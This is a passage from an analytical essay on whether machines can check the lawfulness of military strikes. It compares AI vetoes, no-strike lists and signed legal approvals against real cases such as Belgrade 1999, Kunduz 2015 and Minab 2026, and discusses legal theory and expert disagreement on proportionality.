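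This argument has become stronger since 2021. The United States credits AI systems with generating about 1,000 targets a day in Iran, according to Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026). If each lawyer reviewed ten targets per shift, reviewing them all would take 100 lawyers a day.

*Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) reports that supporters of military AI promise better compliance with the law as well as greater accuracy. But Maven Smart System, the best-known American system, mainly speeds up the choice of targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that a user can pick a target the AI has detected and compare available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. Palantir, which makes Maven, lists six basic capabilities, including target management and generative AI. Legal review is not among them, though the list is not exhaustive.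 In Israel, human legal advisers review proposed targets, including those that AI systems suggest, according to an article in the legal magazine *JUSTICE*.

General-purpose chatbots can already give a legal opinion on a strike. Futurism reports that one called an American "double-tap" strike illegal. In such a strike, a second attack follows the first on the same target. This is modest evidence that a machine could judge lawfulness, because a single answer about a widely criticized strike does not show how the chatbot would handle a close case or incomplete intelligence.

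A military would probably have to review the legality of such a machine before building it into a weapon. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the law requires this review for every new weapon, means or method of warfare.

### Whether a refusal is harmless

Grimal and Pollard argue, third, that a malfunction would do less harm in their machine than in an autonomous weapon, because their machine can only withhold force. They suggest that the machine might have saved Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner that the American warship *Vincennes* shot down in 1988. It could have detected the signal that identified the plane as civilian, and the ship might not have fired.

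But withholding force can also kill. If an attacking fighter had copied a civilian signal, the same refusal could have led to the deaths of the ship's crew. A machine that wrongly blocked an order to intercept a missile would leave the people in the missile's path undefended. Grimal and Pollard accept that their checks may slightly increase the danger to a pilot in a dogfight, and they expect the pilot to have too little time for the third stage. The increase in danger could be much larger for a ship or a city under attack. A veto is relatively safe when the commander can wait and correct a mistake, as with the launcher in the yard if it is not about to fire.

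Holland Michel raises a different objection in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, worrying that commanders would lose the ability to comply with the law deliberately, which many people consider necessary for the lawful use of autonomous weapons. A commander whose weapon blocks an unlawful attack has not chosen to follow the law, even if the result looks the same from outside. This difference matters little to the civilians who survive, but it matters more for the commander's later decisions, especially with weapons that have no such check. Superiors could at least use a record of blocked orders to identify commanders who keep giving them.

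Commanders would also have to decide whether to trust a refusal that surprised them. Simpson describes a move by AlphaGo, a program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. The program estimated the chance that a human would play the move at one in 10,000. Experts first thought the move was a mistake, but it helped win the game. Commanders would rarely get such clear evidence that a refusal was correct. If the rocket launcher later fired on the colonel's troops, everyone would see the harm from the refusal, but nobody could point to the people in the yard who would otherwise have died.

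## The case for machine checks on fixed rules only

Unlike a machine that judges lawfulness, a machine that only enforces fixed rules never has to decide whether five expected deaths are excessive. People have already turned each of its rules into something it can test, such as a distance, a date or a signature. It blocks any strike that breaks a rule and leaves everything else to commanders and their lawyers.

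Assaad and Dorsey come close to this position. They want militaries to build legal requirements into AI systems "where technically possible", but they doubt this is possible for proportionality. Commanders would remain responsible for weighing civilian harm.

Fixed rules also reduce the worry about a supplier's veto, because officers can inspect them in a way that nobody can inspect a trained model's dispositions. An officer can read a list of protected hospitals before a war, correct a wrong entry, and see afterward which entry blocked a strike.

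### No-strike lists and geographic limits

Armed forces already keep no-strike lists of places they must not attack, such as hospitals, schools and embassies. Planners normally compare targets with the list themselves. A weapon system could enforce it in four steps:

1. Specialists record each site's outline, its category and the date of the last check.
2. A responsible officer signs the list, and the crew loads it before the mission.
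3. Before release, the system calculates the distance from the aim point to every listed site.
4. If any distance is smaller than a set buffer, the system blocks the release.

The buffer has to allow for both the blast and the weapon's inaccuracy. If fragments are dangerous out to 90 meters and the bomb may land 10 meters off, the buffer must be at least 100 meters. Around a single point, a buffer that wide puts π × 0.1², or about 0.03 square kilometers, off limits to attack. Fifty such sites, spaced so that their buffers don't overlap, would rule out 16 percent of a 10-square-kilometer town. Listing every home would protect the whole town, but it would also block lawful attacks on any enemy forces there.

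A geographic limit can also allow a weapon to fire only inside an area that the commander draws, rather than barring it from listed sites. This protects any hospital outside the area, even one the planners didn't know about, whereas a no-strike list protects only the hospitals on it.

A correct entry can still conflict with the law. A hospital can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for harmful acts outside its medical role and ignores a warning to stop. The list therefore needs an override, because otherwise an enemy could safely place rocket launchers in hospital courtyards. The machine can check that someone with the right authority has used the override.

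### A short list of forbidden acts

Some prohibitions depend on what people are doing, such as whether they are surrendering. In 2018, Australian researchers proposed "minimally-just autonomy", an ethical minimum for autonomous weapons. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, a weapon would have to learn to avoid protected objects and recognize signals of surrender. It would not have to decide whether an attack was justified overall.

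To build such a check, people would first list the forbidden acts, and engineers would give each one a test that the weapon can run using its sensors. One test might detect a red cross on a roof, and another a white flag. The system would repeat the tests for as long as it could still stop, and a match would block the attack.

The rule against attacking people who surrender is fixed, but recognizing surrender requires interpretation. A camera system would have to distinguish a man raising his arms from a man throwing a grenade. General Mike Murray, who then headed the US Army's modernization command, said in 2021 that experimental algorithms could identify targets with about 98.8 percent accuracy, according to Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War*. The Army had accepted 80 percent from Cold War tank gunners. Surrender is probably harder to recognize than a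 tank, and even at 98.8 percent accuracy, an algorithm would get 12 cases in 1,000 wrong.

Weapons that followed preset criteria have already misidentified targets. In 2003, Patriot air defense batteries in automated mode killed three American and British pilots. A rule against firing on friendly aircraft does not help if the system mistakes one for an enemy missile.

Rules about the weapon's own actions are more dependable. For example, a machine needs only a counter and a record of approvals to check the rule "Do not fire again at the same point without a new approval."

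### Signed legal approvals

A third method leaves the legal judgment to a lawyer and has the weapon check that the lawyer made it. Murray recalled that in Afghanistan a lawyer was always beside him at the map board, but he warned that future wars might not leave even 30 seconds to discuss a decision with one. A signed approval would let the lawyer decide earlier and attach the decision to the mission.

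Take the rocket launcher in the warehouse yard. A military lawyer reviews the video, the choice of weapon and the expected civilian harm. The lawyer then approves one small missile, aimed within ten meters of the launcher, between 1:30 and 2:15 p.m., and signs the approval electronically. Before release, the weapon system checks:

- **Signature:** an authorized lawyer signed this approval, and nobody has altered it.
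- **Scope:** the aim point, the type of weapon and the number of missiles all match.
- **Expiry:** the approval is still in force.
- **Withdrawal:** the lawyer has not canceled it, as far as the system can tell.

The commander must also give a valid order, so neither the commander nor the lawyer can launch the attack alone.

The signature relies on a pair of keys. In a toy version, the lawyer keeps the number 7 private, and the weapon holds the public numbers 3 and 33. The lawyer's computer condenses the approval into a short number, say 4. To sign it, the computer raises 4 to the seventh power and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

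4^7 = 16,384, which leaves 16.

The weapon raises the signature, 16, to the third power and again divides by 33:

16^3 = 4,096, which leaves 4.

This matches the approval. If someone moved the aim point, the altered approval might condense to 5, and the check would fail. Anyone can break this toy version by factoring 33 into 3 × 11 and using those factors to work out the private number. Real systems of this type use numbers of more than 600 digits, which are far harder to factor. An enemy who captured the weapon would find only the public numbers and could not use them to sign a new approval.

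The device turns part of the legal question into an authentication question. The weapon checks whether an authorized lawyer approved this strike, with this weapon, for this period, and no longer has to determine whether the strike is lawful. The device can ensure that no strike goes ahead without a valid approval, provided that the private keys stay secret, nobody can bypass the check, and the weapon has accurate position and time data. In that respect it resembles the coded locks on nuclear weapons.

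The machine check cannot establish that the approval was right, because the lawyer may have misjudged the harm or relied on false information. It also cannot establish that the approval is still right. When the bus of children stops at the gate just before two o'clock, the check still passes because the signature is genuine, the aim point is in scope and the approval has not expired.

A shorter expiry reduces this risk. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each hour that something happens to make the strike unlawful. An approval used after an hour would be out of date 2 percent of the time. After a day, the chance would be

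1 − 0.98^24 ≈ 0.38,

or 38 percent. But hourly approvals would require 24 reviews a day for each target, and a hurried lawyer might renew them without looking. The lawyer could also cancel an approval by radio. If the enemy jams the signal, the weapon must either block strikes it cannot confirm or accept approvals that the lawyer may have withdrawn.

A genuine signature does not prove that anyone properly reviewed the decision. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control, as Oliverio reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The Cove describes a commander who has 90 seconds to authorize a target that an AI recommended, with 30 seconds for legal advice. It proposes five questions for the legal officer, including whether evidence independent of the AI supports the target, where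 the data came from, and what the officer would ask with ten more seconds. The approval form could require answers to these questions, but the weapon could check only that the officer had entered them.

### Legal review of nuclear plans

American nuclear forces already rely on legal judgments made in advance. US guidance published in 2013 requires nuclear plans to follow the principles of distinction and proportionality. When military lawyers clear a prepared strike option, their clearance resembles a signed approval limited to particular targets and weapons.

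According to public descriptions of the launch message, nothing in it shows the crews that a lawyer reviewed the plan. Adding a lawyer's signature would be technically simple. It would stop crews from carrying out an option that no lawyer had approved, but it could also block a lawful order if an attack had killed the lawyers meant to sign a new option.

A signature would also leave out the reason for the strike, which lawyers can only assume when they review a plan in peacetime. Destroying a missile base near a city might be proportionate if its missiles were about to kill millions, but excessive as punishment for a border clash. The targets and the plan number would be the same in both cases. Lawyers could approve the plan "only in response to a nuclear attack", but somebody would then have to declare that the condition had been met. If that person were the president, the approval would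 do little to limit the president's power.

### Belgrade, 1999

On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. In Beijing that June, Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering gave the US government's explanation that the CIA had meant to target a Yugoslav arms agency nearby. Intelligence officers had estimated the agency's position from street addresses and got it wrong. Reviewers then checked the target against databases that still placed the embassy at an address it had left in 1996. China did not accept this explanation.

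According to the American account, the strike passed a check meant to detect protected buildings, but the recorded locations of both the arms agency and the embassy were wrong. A machine enforcing a no-strike list would have used the same outdated address for the embassy and allowed the strike. A lawyer's signed approval would have listed the embassy's coordinates under the arms agency's name, so the weapon would have accepted it too.

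### Kunduz, 2015

On October 3, 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour and killed 42 people. The US military's investigation, published in 2016, found that the crew had mistaken the hospital for a Taliban-held building about 400 meters away. The crew had taken off early without the no-strike list, and a communications failure kept them from receiving it in flight.

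The crew had the right coordinates for the Taliban-held building, but the aircraft's sensors pointed to an open field, so the crew looked for a building that matched the description they had received and settled on the hospital. About a minute before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters. Staff there had a no-strike list that included the hospital, but nobody noticed the match.

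The strike therefore passed human review even though headquarters had the information to stop it. An automatic comparison of the coordinates would have caught the error. So would a signed approval limited to the Taliban-held building, because the aircraft had correctly reported where it was aiming. A weapon that could not fire without a current no-strike list would also have prevented the attack, though the same rule might leave troops without air support if a radio failed.

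### Minab, 2026

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. In July, leaders had still not ordered the standard review of the intelligence behind the strike, according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold its findings until after the midterm elections. It had not released them by early December.

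In findings published in September, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The US government rejected the report. The explanation of how planners chose the building still comes mainly from leaks about the Pentagon's inquiry.

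The building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Between 2013 and 2016 it was fenced off and became a school with playgrounds and brightly painted walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency still labeled it a military target, and officers at Central Command reportedly used that label without checking it against current images. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* points out that a legal review based on the same data would not have found the error. A lawyer's signed approval would therefore probably have been valid, even though it mistakenly treated a school as a military target.

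A machine check against a no-strike list would have helped only if the school was on the list. The Pentagon had cut the teams that help draw up these lists by 90 percent, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026).

An expiry date on the target data would have been more useful. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), CNN's sources said that the targeting software had repeatedly warned users to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency". A fixed rule could block strikes on any fixed target that nobody had rechecked in the previous 90 days. The machine would need only the date of the last check, not the ability to recognize a school. The rule would also support the legal duty to take all feasible precautions, since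 Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called the use of outdated intelligence a failure to do so.

An official in a hurry could still mark the target as rechecked without looking. Another safeguard would compare the military's label with other sources. Targeting staff had missed a note identifying the site as a school. The Decoder reports that some experts want software to check targets against public maps and flag conflicts for a person to examine.

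Accounts of AI's role in the strike differ. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed human error. A later Bloomberg investigation, summarized in Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), listed overreliance on AI among the causes. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) suggests that AI may amplify existing failures without creating the faulty intelligence. A check that blocks targets based on outdated data would apply whether a person or an AI had proposed them.

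The table compares what three automatic checks would probably have done:

| Strike | No-strike list with the entries of the time | Signed approval for the intended target | Block on outdated target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | Allowed it, because the embassy's address was wrong | Allowed it, because the approval would have had the wrong coordinates | Stopped it only if a recheck had found the embassy |
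| Kunduz | Stopped it, if the comparison was automatic | Stopped it, because the hospital was out of scope | Made no difference, because the crew misidentified the building |
| Minab | Allowed it, unless the school was listed | Allowed it, because the lawyer would have seen the same label | Stopped it, if someone had examined current images |

### Attacks that break no listed rule

People who want machines to do more reply that most unlawful attacks break no listed rule. Nobody appears to have counted, but this is plausible because the requirements of proportionality and precautions apply to every attack and depend on circumstances that no list can specify in advance. The colonel's first order, for the 500-pound bomb, was unlawful because a smaller missile would have been enough. The warehouse yard was not a protected site, and a careless lawyer could have signed the approval.

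Belgrade, Kunduz and Minab are also cases that favor fixed rules, because all three apparently involved mistakes about a building. A commander who wants to destroy a village in revenge can get past a check for listed sites by choosing a village that has none.

In its other case from February 28, the UN mission found that American missiles had scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and a residential area in Lamerd, killing 22 civilians. Central Command denies responsibility. A no-strike list could include the sports complex but could hardly include every house.

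A ceiling on expected civilian deaths would block some of these attacks. But a limit of five would allow an attack that killed four civilians for almost no military advantage, and would block one that killed six but saved hundreds of people. Adjusting the limit for military advantage would require the judgment that fixed rules were supposed to avoid.

Minab also partly supports the case for a full legality judge. A machine that examined current satellite images could have detected the playgrounds even if every official had ignored the warnings. Supporters of fixed rules could accept that machine as an adviser and add a rule that if it flags a problem, a named lawyer must respond and sign again before the weapon will fire. The lawyer could still be wrong, but the second signature would show that the lawyer had seen the warning.

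## Whether lawfulness can be read from the order

All three positions let a machine check who sent an order. A machine could check lawfulness in the same way if the order itself contained the information needed to judge it. Engineers could then build a lawfulness check much like a code check and analyze it with the same methods.

### Two functions

An authenticity check is a function with two inputs:

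A(m, k) = genuine or false,

where m is the message and k is the secret key that the sender and receiver agreed on beforehand. With the same message and key, the function gives the same answer in peacetime and in the middle of a battle.

Lawfulness has more inputs:

L(m, w, i) = lawful or unlawful.

Here w is the state of the world, and i is what the commander knew or should have known. Proportionality depends mainly on i, because the law judges an attack by the harm a commander could expect. If a family is hiding in a cellar that no feasible search would have revealed, their deaths do not make the strike unlawful. Other legal questions depend on w, whatever anyone believes. For example, the law of armed conflict applies only if there is an armed conflict. Just Security's *Unlawful Orders and Killing Shipwrecked Boat Strike Survivors* argues that the American strikes on suspected drug boats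 in 2025 came under the stricter rules of human rights law, because the United States was not in an armed conflict with any cartel. The administration had told Congress that there was such a conflict.

Authentication also relies on a key that is not in the message. But the key is short (a 12-digit code contains only about 40 bits), people choose it in advance, and later events do not change it. Nobody can list beforehand all the facts that might affect whether a strike is lawful, and those facts keep changing after the commander sends the order.

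Suppose a commander sends an aircrew the order "Destroy the railway bridge at 11:40." The enemy moves ammunition over the bridge. In one version of the day, the bridge is empty. In the other, a crowded passenger train has stopped on it, the commander can see the train on live video, and waiting ten minutes would cost nothing. The order is lawful in the first case and unlawful in the second:

L(m, w₁, i₁) = lawful

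L(m, w₂, i₂) = unlawful

If two orders are worded identically but only one is lawful, a test that uses only the message must give the same result for both, so it gets one of them wrong. A more powerful computer would not change that.

Randomizing the test does not help either. If the test refuses this message with probability r, its false refusal rate for the lawful order is r and its wrongful compliance rate for the unlawful one is 1 − r, so the two rates add up to 1. To reduce wrongful compliance to one in a million, the test would have to refuse the lawful order 999,999 times in a million.

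The commander could write a better order, such as "Destroy the bridge at 11:40 unless civilians are on it." This order is lawful whether or not civilians are there. The crew would know what to check, but somebody would still have to look at the bridge.

### The bridge at Grdelica

A similar case occurred on April 12, 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia. An aircraft launched two laser-guided bombs at a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia, which NATO said was part of a supply route for Serb forces. A committee at the ICTY, the United Nations war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, later reviewed the attack. The person guiding the first bomb saw movement on the bridge too late to divert the bomb, and it cut a passenger coach in half. The bridge was still standing, so the same person aimed the second bomb at the other end, but the train had slid forward and the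 bomb hit it too. At least ten people died.

The crew's assignment for both bombs was to destroy the bridge, but the committee assessed the bombs differently. It considered the bridge a legitimate target and found too little evidence to justify investigating the first bomb. Its members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless in launching the second, though they agreed not to recommend an investigation.

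Recklessness depends on what the crew knew and how much time they had, and the order could not show how much time that was. Ekkehard Wenz, a German who analyzed NATO's video of the attack, argued that the crew had considerably longer to react than NATO claimed. The committee thought that even on his estimate they probably had less than seven or eight seconds.

### Signed facts

A legality judge therefore needs information from outside the order, and its designers would want to protect that information from forgery. A drone's camera could sign every image it produced, but a valid signature would show only that the image was genuine, not that anyone had understood the scene correctly. General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, said that smoke and clouds covered the Grdelica bridge as the second bomb approached. A signed image of the smoke would have been authentic without showing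 what was on the bridge.

Two days after Grdelica, NATO aircraft bombed vehicles near Djakovica in Kosovo and killed about 70 to 75 people. According to NATO, the vehicles looked like tractors on the cockpit video but like military vehicles to the pilots at about 15,000 feet. Both observations came from genuine sources, so a commander could not have decided which one to believe by checking signatures. An order to suspend the attacks until someone could verify the target apparently came at about 1 p.m., nearly two hours after the first bomb.

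Information that was true when a sensor recorded it can also be false by the time the weapon arrives. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organization, explains that armed forces must take account of changes on the ground rather than rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm. A time stamp would show how old an image was, but not whether a train had arrived since.

There is also no single level of certainty at which a machine could stop looking. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject the common idea that the law sets a particular threshold of certainty. A designer who programmed the machine to approve any target identified with at least 90 percent certainty would be adding their own rule.

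### Whether the engineers' principles could replace the facts

Nuclear engineers use isolation, incompatibility and inoperability to make weapons safe without knowing in advance how an accident will happen. If the same principles worked for lawfulness, a machine might not need to know what was on the bridge.

Isolation works in a weapon because the firing signal enters by its own route, through the stronglink. Unlawful orders come from the same commanders as lawful ones, over the same networks and with the same codes, so a barrier that stopped one kind would stop both. Signed legal approvals would create a separate route, but then the lawyer would be separating lawful orders from unlawful ones instead of the barrier.

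Incompatibility depends on the unique signal. *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Spray and Cooper, 1993) describes the signal's purpose as "an unambiguous communication of intent to detonate". A commander who orders a massacre has that intent and will send the correct signal.

No comparable signal accompanies only lawful orders. An army could invent one, but someone would have to judge whether each order was lawful before attaching the signal. A commander who knew the signal could also attach it to an unlawful order. This risk does not arise with fires, because a fire cannot learn a pattern.

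Spray and Cooper explain that the unique signal also spares engineers from having to predict how the wiring between the input device and the stronglink will behave in a crash, as long as that wiring never stores the pattern. Only the devices at the two ends have to respond predictably. A legality judge would not have this advantage, because any camera, map or database that supplied a fact could change the judge's answer. At Minab, one outdated label appears to have been enough to make a school look like a military target.

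The third principle, inoperability, depends on knowing in advance which kind of failure is safe. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) compares inoperability to the small tube in a fire sprinkler that melts early and releases the water. The safe failure is clear in both cases, because a burning room needs water and everyone wants a nuclear weapon in a burning plane to be inoperable.

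Refusing an order is not always the safe outcome. Let p be the chance that an order is unlawful, C the harm from carrying it out if it is unlawful, and R the harm from refusing it if it is lawful. Refusal has the lower expected harm when

p × C > (1 − p) × R.

For the weapon in the burning plane, p is the chance that a signal reaching it is accidental. Losing that weapon does essentially no harm, so R is zero. The weapon should therefore stay inert however small p is, and the engineers don't have to estimate p.

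Now suppose a missile is heading for a ship with 200 sailors aboard. The captain orders an interceptor launched, and falling debris might kill two people in a fishing boat. If a wrong refusal would cost 200 lives and wrong compliance two, refusal has the lower expected harm only when

p × 2 > (1 − p) × 200,

which requires p to be above 99 percent. The law does not reduce to a count of lives, but the example shows that "when in doubt, refuse" can be a dangerous rule.

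Inoperability is still of some use when an attack can wait. If the rocket launcher in the warehouse yard is not about to fire, R is small and refusal is a reasonable default, as long as the machine can reverse it. A weaklink fails permanently, and if a legality judge did the same, one mistaken refusal would permanently disable the weapon. But the order may also omit whether the attack can wait.

### Orders unlawful on their face

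Some orders are unlawful in all circumstances, and a machine could recognize these from the message alone. An order to leave no survivors, for example, is an order to deny quarter, which means refusing to spare enemies who surrender or can no longer fight. The Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* prohibits fighting on that basis in both civil wars and wars between states. For such an order, L(m, w, i) is "unlawful" for every possible w and i.

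According to Maurer (2026), in *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law*, the law professor Mark Osiel defines a manifestly unlawful order in much the same way, as one that is criminal regardless of the tactical circumstances. A filter that caught these orders would be simple to build and worth having, and it would show that lawfulness can sometimes be read from an order.

Few unlawful orders are so explicit, though. The manual's own example of a clearly illegal order is one "to fire upon the shipwrecked". This describes the order together with its circumstances. A commander would more likely say "Fire on the boats", which could be a lawful order. The wording of the orders in this table is invented:

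| Order | Lawful if | Unlawful if |
|---|---|---|
| "Leave no survivors." | Never | Always |
| "Fire on the boats." | They are landing craft bringing enemy troops ashore | They are lifeboats carrying defenseless survivors |
| "Hit the same position again." | The enemy gun crew is still firing | Only men too badly wounded to fight are left |
| "Clear the village." | The commander wants enemy fighters driven out | The commander wants the villagers killed |

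The two best-known convictions for killing shipwreck survivors depended on what the sailors could see. In one case, a German submarine sank the *Llandovery Castle*, a Canadian hospital ship, in June 1918, and the submarine's crew fired on the lifeboats. A German court held in 1921 that the rule against this was "simple and is universally known", so the crew should have refused. The court added that subordinates can usually assume an order is legal, and that exceptions like this one are rare.

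In March 1944 the crew of another German submarine used a machine gun and grenades against survivors of the *Peleus*, a Greek ship they had sunk. The legal adviser to the British court that tried them acknowledged that no sailor carries "a library of international law", but he thought it must have been obvious to "the most rudimentary intelligence" that the order to attack the survivors was unlawful. The court sentenced the captain and two others to death. In both cases the killing was plainly criminal because the people in the water were helpless, which the sailors could tell without relying on the order.

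American law also takes the circumstances into account. In the case of Lieutenant William Calley, convicted over the massacre at My Lai in Vietnam, a military appeals court asked whether a person of ordinary sense would know "under the circumstances" that the order was unlawful. For example, shipwrecked enemies lose their protection if they keep fighting, but not merely because someone might rescue them, as Just Security explains. In September 2025, American forces reportedly killed two men clinging to a wrecked boat in a second strike. A commander could order such an attack in the same words as any other follow-up strike.

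A filter that looked for forbidden phrases would also be easy to evade, because a commander who wanted no survivors could send the survivors' coordinates instead. It could refuse lawful orders too. Under the US Navy's handbook on the law of naval operations, personnel should not read an order as implicitly authorizing a violation if another reading is reasonably available, so "Clear the village" would normally mean driving out the enemy. To choose between the readings, a machine would need information about what the commander was trying to do and who was in the village.

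Maurer, who has served as a military lawyer, writes that orders unlawful on their face are rare and that most problematic ones are "in shades of gray". He notes that American military law does not exactly define an unlawful order, and he wants Congress to write a definition. His draft includes orders to commit a crime and orders beyond the authority of the person who gives them. A clear definition would help a machine that already had the facts, but the text of the bridge order alone would still not be enough to determine whether the order directed a crime.

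### Rules, standards and unsettled cases

A rule may not settle a case even when all the facts are known. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this in 1958 with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly bans cars, but it is unclear whether it bans roller skates or toy cars. Hart wrote that general words have "a core of settled meaning" surrounded by "a penumbra of debatable cases" (reproduced in Harvard's *Legal Theory*).

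Hart later called this feature of rules their "open texture". In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, he traces it to two limits on the people who write rules. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. For example, nobody has chosen between a child's pleasure and a quiet park until a child arrives with an electric toy car. A machine with better sensors could identify the toy car exactly, but it could not find out whether the rule-makers wanted to keep it out, because they had not decided.

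Hart's critic Lon Fuller thought that words alone could not settle even the clear cases. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, recounts Fuller's counterexample of a working military truck that some patriots want to put on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller doubted that the rule against vehicles should keep it out. He thought people always have to know what a rule is for before they can apply it.

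Borderline cases like the war memorial are much harder to invent for the ban on denying quarter. Hart explains why a firm rule suits some conduct, such as killing. Killing matters so much to people that few other circumstances change their view of it, so lawmakers can forbid it in general and list a few exceptions, such as self-defense. The ban on killing helpless survivors works similarly, which is why lawyers can often recognize a violation quickly once they know the facts.

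Proportionality is more like Hart's example of "due care", the legal duty not to injure others carelessly. The care that a driver owes varies with the traffic, the weather and the reason for the journey. Lawyers call such a requirement a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a standard gets its content afterward. A pilot can know in advance that a rule forbids bombing within 100 meters of a listed hospital, but may learn only from a later inquiry whether the civilian harm from an attack was excessive. A legality judge would have to make that assessment before the weapon fired.

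Standards still have clear cases at the extremes. Killing 200 people in an apartment building to destroy one parked army truck would be excessive by any reasonable measure. A machine with good information could recognize such attacks without having to resolve close cases.

Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, disputes Hart's claim that law is necessarily more open-textured than the language it uses. A legal system could apply the words of its rules strictly and keep the memorial truck out of the park. Armed forces could likewise have their machines apply certain rules strictly, as supporters of fixed rules propose. Hart warned that strictness settles future cases "in advance, but also in the dark". Applying even the strictest rule also requires facts, because a guard has to see what is coming through the park gate.

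### An AI with access to the facts

The identical orders show that an order alone does not contain enough information to tell whether it is lawful. A legality check therefore cannot work like a coded lock, which examines only the message and a stored key. An AI with other sources of information might still judge well. The machine Grimal and Pollard proposed would not rely on the order alone, since it would keep verifying the target until the attack.

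People depend on outside information too. Even an expert military lawyer could not distinguish the two bridge orders by their text alone. An AI might notice facts that people miss. According to Clark, the person guiding the first bomb at Grdelica was watching a screen about five inches across and concentrating on the aim point. A second system watching the tracks leading to the bridge might have spotted the train sooner, but this would have helped only if the system recognized the train while the crew could still steer the bomb away.

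## Whether legal experts agree on what is lawful

Nuclear engineers can count failures because they have defined a nuclear detonation exactly. Counting a legality judge's errors requires knowing which orders were lawful, and lawyers can disagree about that even when they accept the same facts. Some disputes are about how to apply a rule, such as how many civilian deaths are excessive. Others are about which rules apply, or whether a soldier may question an order at all.

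### An experiment on proportionality

De Wijze, Statman and colleagues tested how reliably people apply the proportionality rule in *Unreliable Protection* (2020). According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, they surveyed 289 academics from 11 countries who study the law or ethics of war, 234 military officers from the United States and Israel, and 960 American citizens. Everyone read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much civilian harm would be legitimate in each.

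The researchers checked whether experts gave similar answers, whether the answers changed with relevant facts, and whether irrelevant influences biased them. Academics and officers understood the rule in the abstract and, unlike the lay participants, responded well to relevant facts. But neither group reached reasonable agreement in its judgments.

An invented example shows how both findings can be true. One officer would accept two civilian deaths to destroy a radar station and four to destroy a headquarters, while another would accept 20 and 40. Both allow twice the harm for the more valuable target, so both respond to the facts. But they would disagree about an attack on either target that was likely to kill ten civilians.

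Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, said the team had hoped experts could supply the coefficient that converts military value into a permitted number of deaths, "but they couldn't". A designer would need the same coefficient to program a machine to judge proportionality.

The Israel Democracy Institute also reports large differences between Americans and non-Americans, among both academics and officers. Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian deaths than American officers. Daniel Statman, a philosopher on the team, described this as a contrast with Israel's "international counterparts", but the only other officers in the study were American. The answers came from a questionnaire and may not predict what either army does in war.

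De Wijze and colleagues conclude that civilians may not get reliable protection even from armies that try to follow the rule. Nobody appears to have replicated the experiment. In a 2022 philosophical follow-up, *In Bello Proportionality*, three of the same researchers argued that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. They suggested approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person deciding and would be even harder to program than the original rule.

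An earlier experiment, *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016), suggests one source of the disagreement. It asked 331 lawyers and legal academics to judge targeted killings of suspected terrorists. Their judgments followed the relevant facts but also correlated strongly with their ideological preferences. Some experts only weighed the military benefit against the harm. Others first considered whether the killing would serve its purpose and whether a less harmful option, such as capture, would work. The correlation with ideology appeared under both methods, so adding steps to a legality test may not remove it. PsyPost (2026) describes later studies, apparently of the general public, in which people on the left and right also differed over acceptable civilian deaths.

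### Whether different numbers mean different law

Three specialists in military law, Laurie Blank, Geoffrey Corn and Eric Jensen, criticized a similar survey by the political scientist Janina Dill because its scenarios lacked context. They argued that a real commander knows more about the enemy and the available weapons than a questionnaire can convey. Dill replied in Just Security's *"Proportionate" Collateral Damage and Why We Should Care About What Civilians Think* that someone still has to weigh lives against military gain after considering all the context, and that a more detailed survey would partly measure how people interpret the details.

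Dill's reply is persuasive about the weighing itself, but experts could still appear to disagree more than they do if each fills in missing context differently. She also doubts that an "accurate proportionality judgment" exists. If none does, a machine cannot have an error rate on close cases, no matter how good its data is.

Another objection is that the law does not require a single number. JINSA, an American advocacy group, explains that the test is whether the attacker made a reasonable assessment at the time, and that "excessive" suggests a large imbalance. On this view, a commander who would accept five deaths and one who would accept 15 could both act lawfully. A machine would then refuse only the attacks that no reasonable commander would order.

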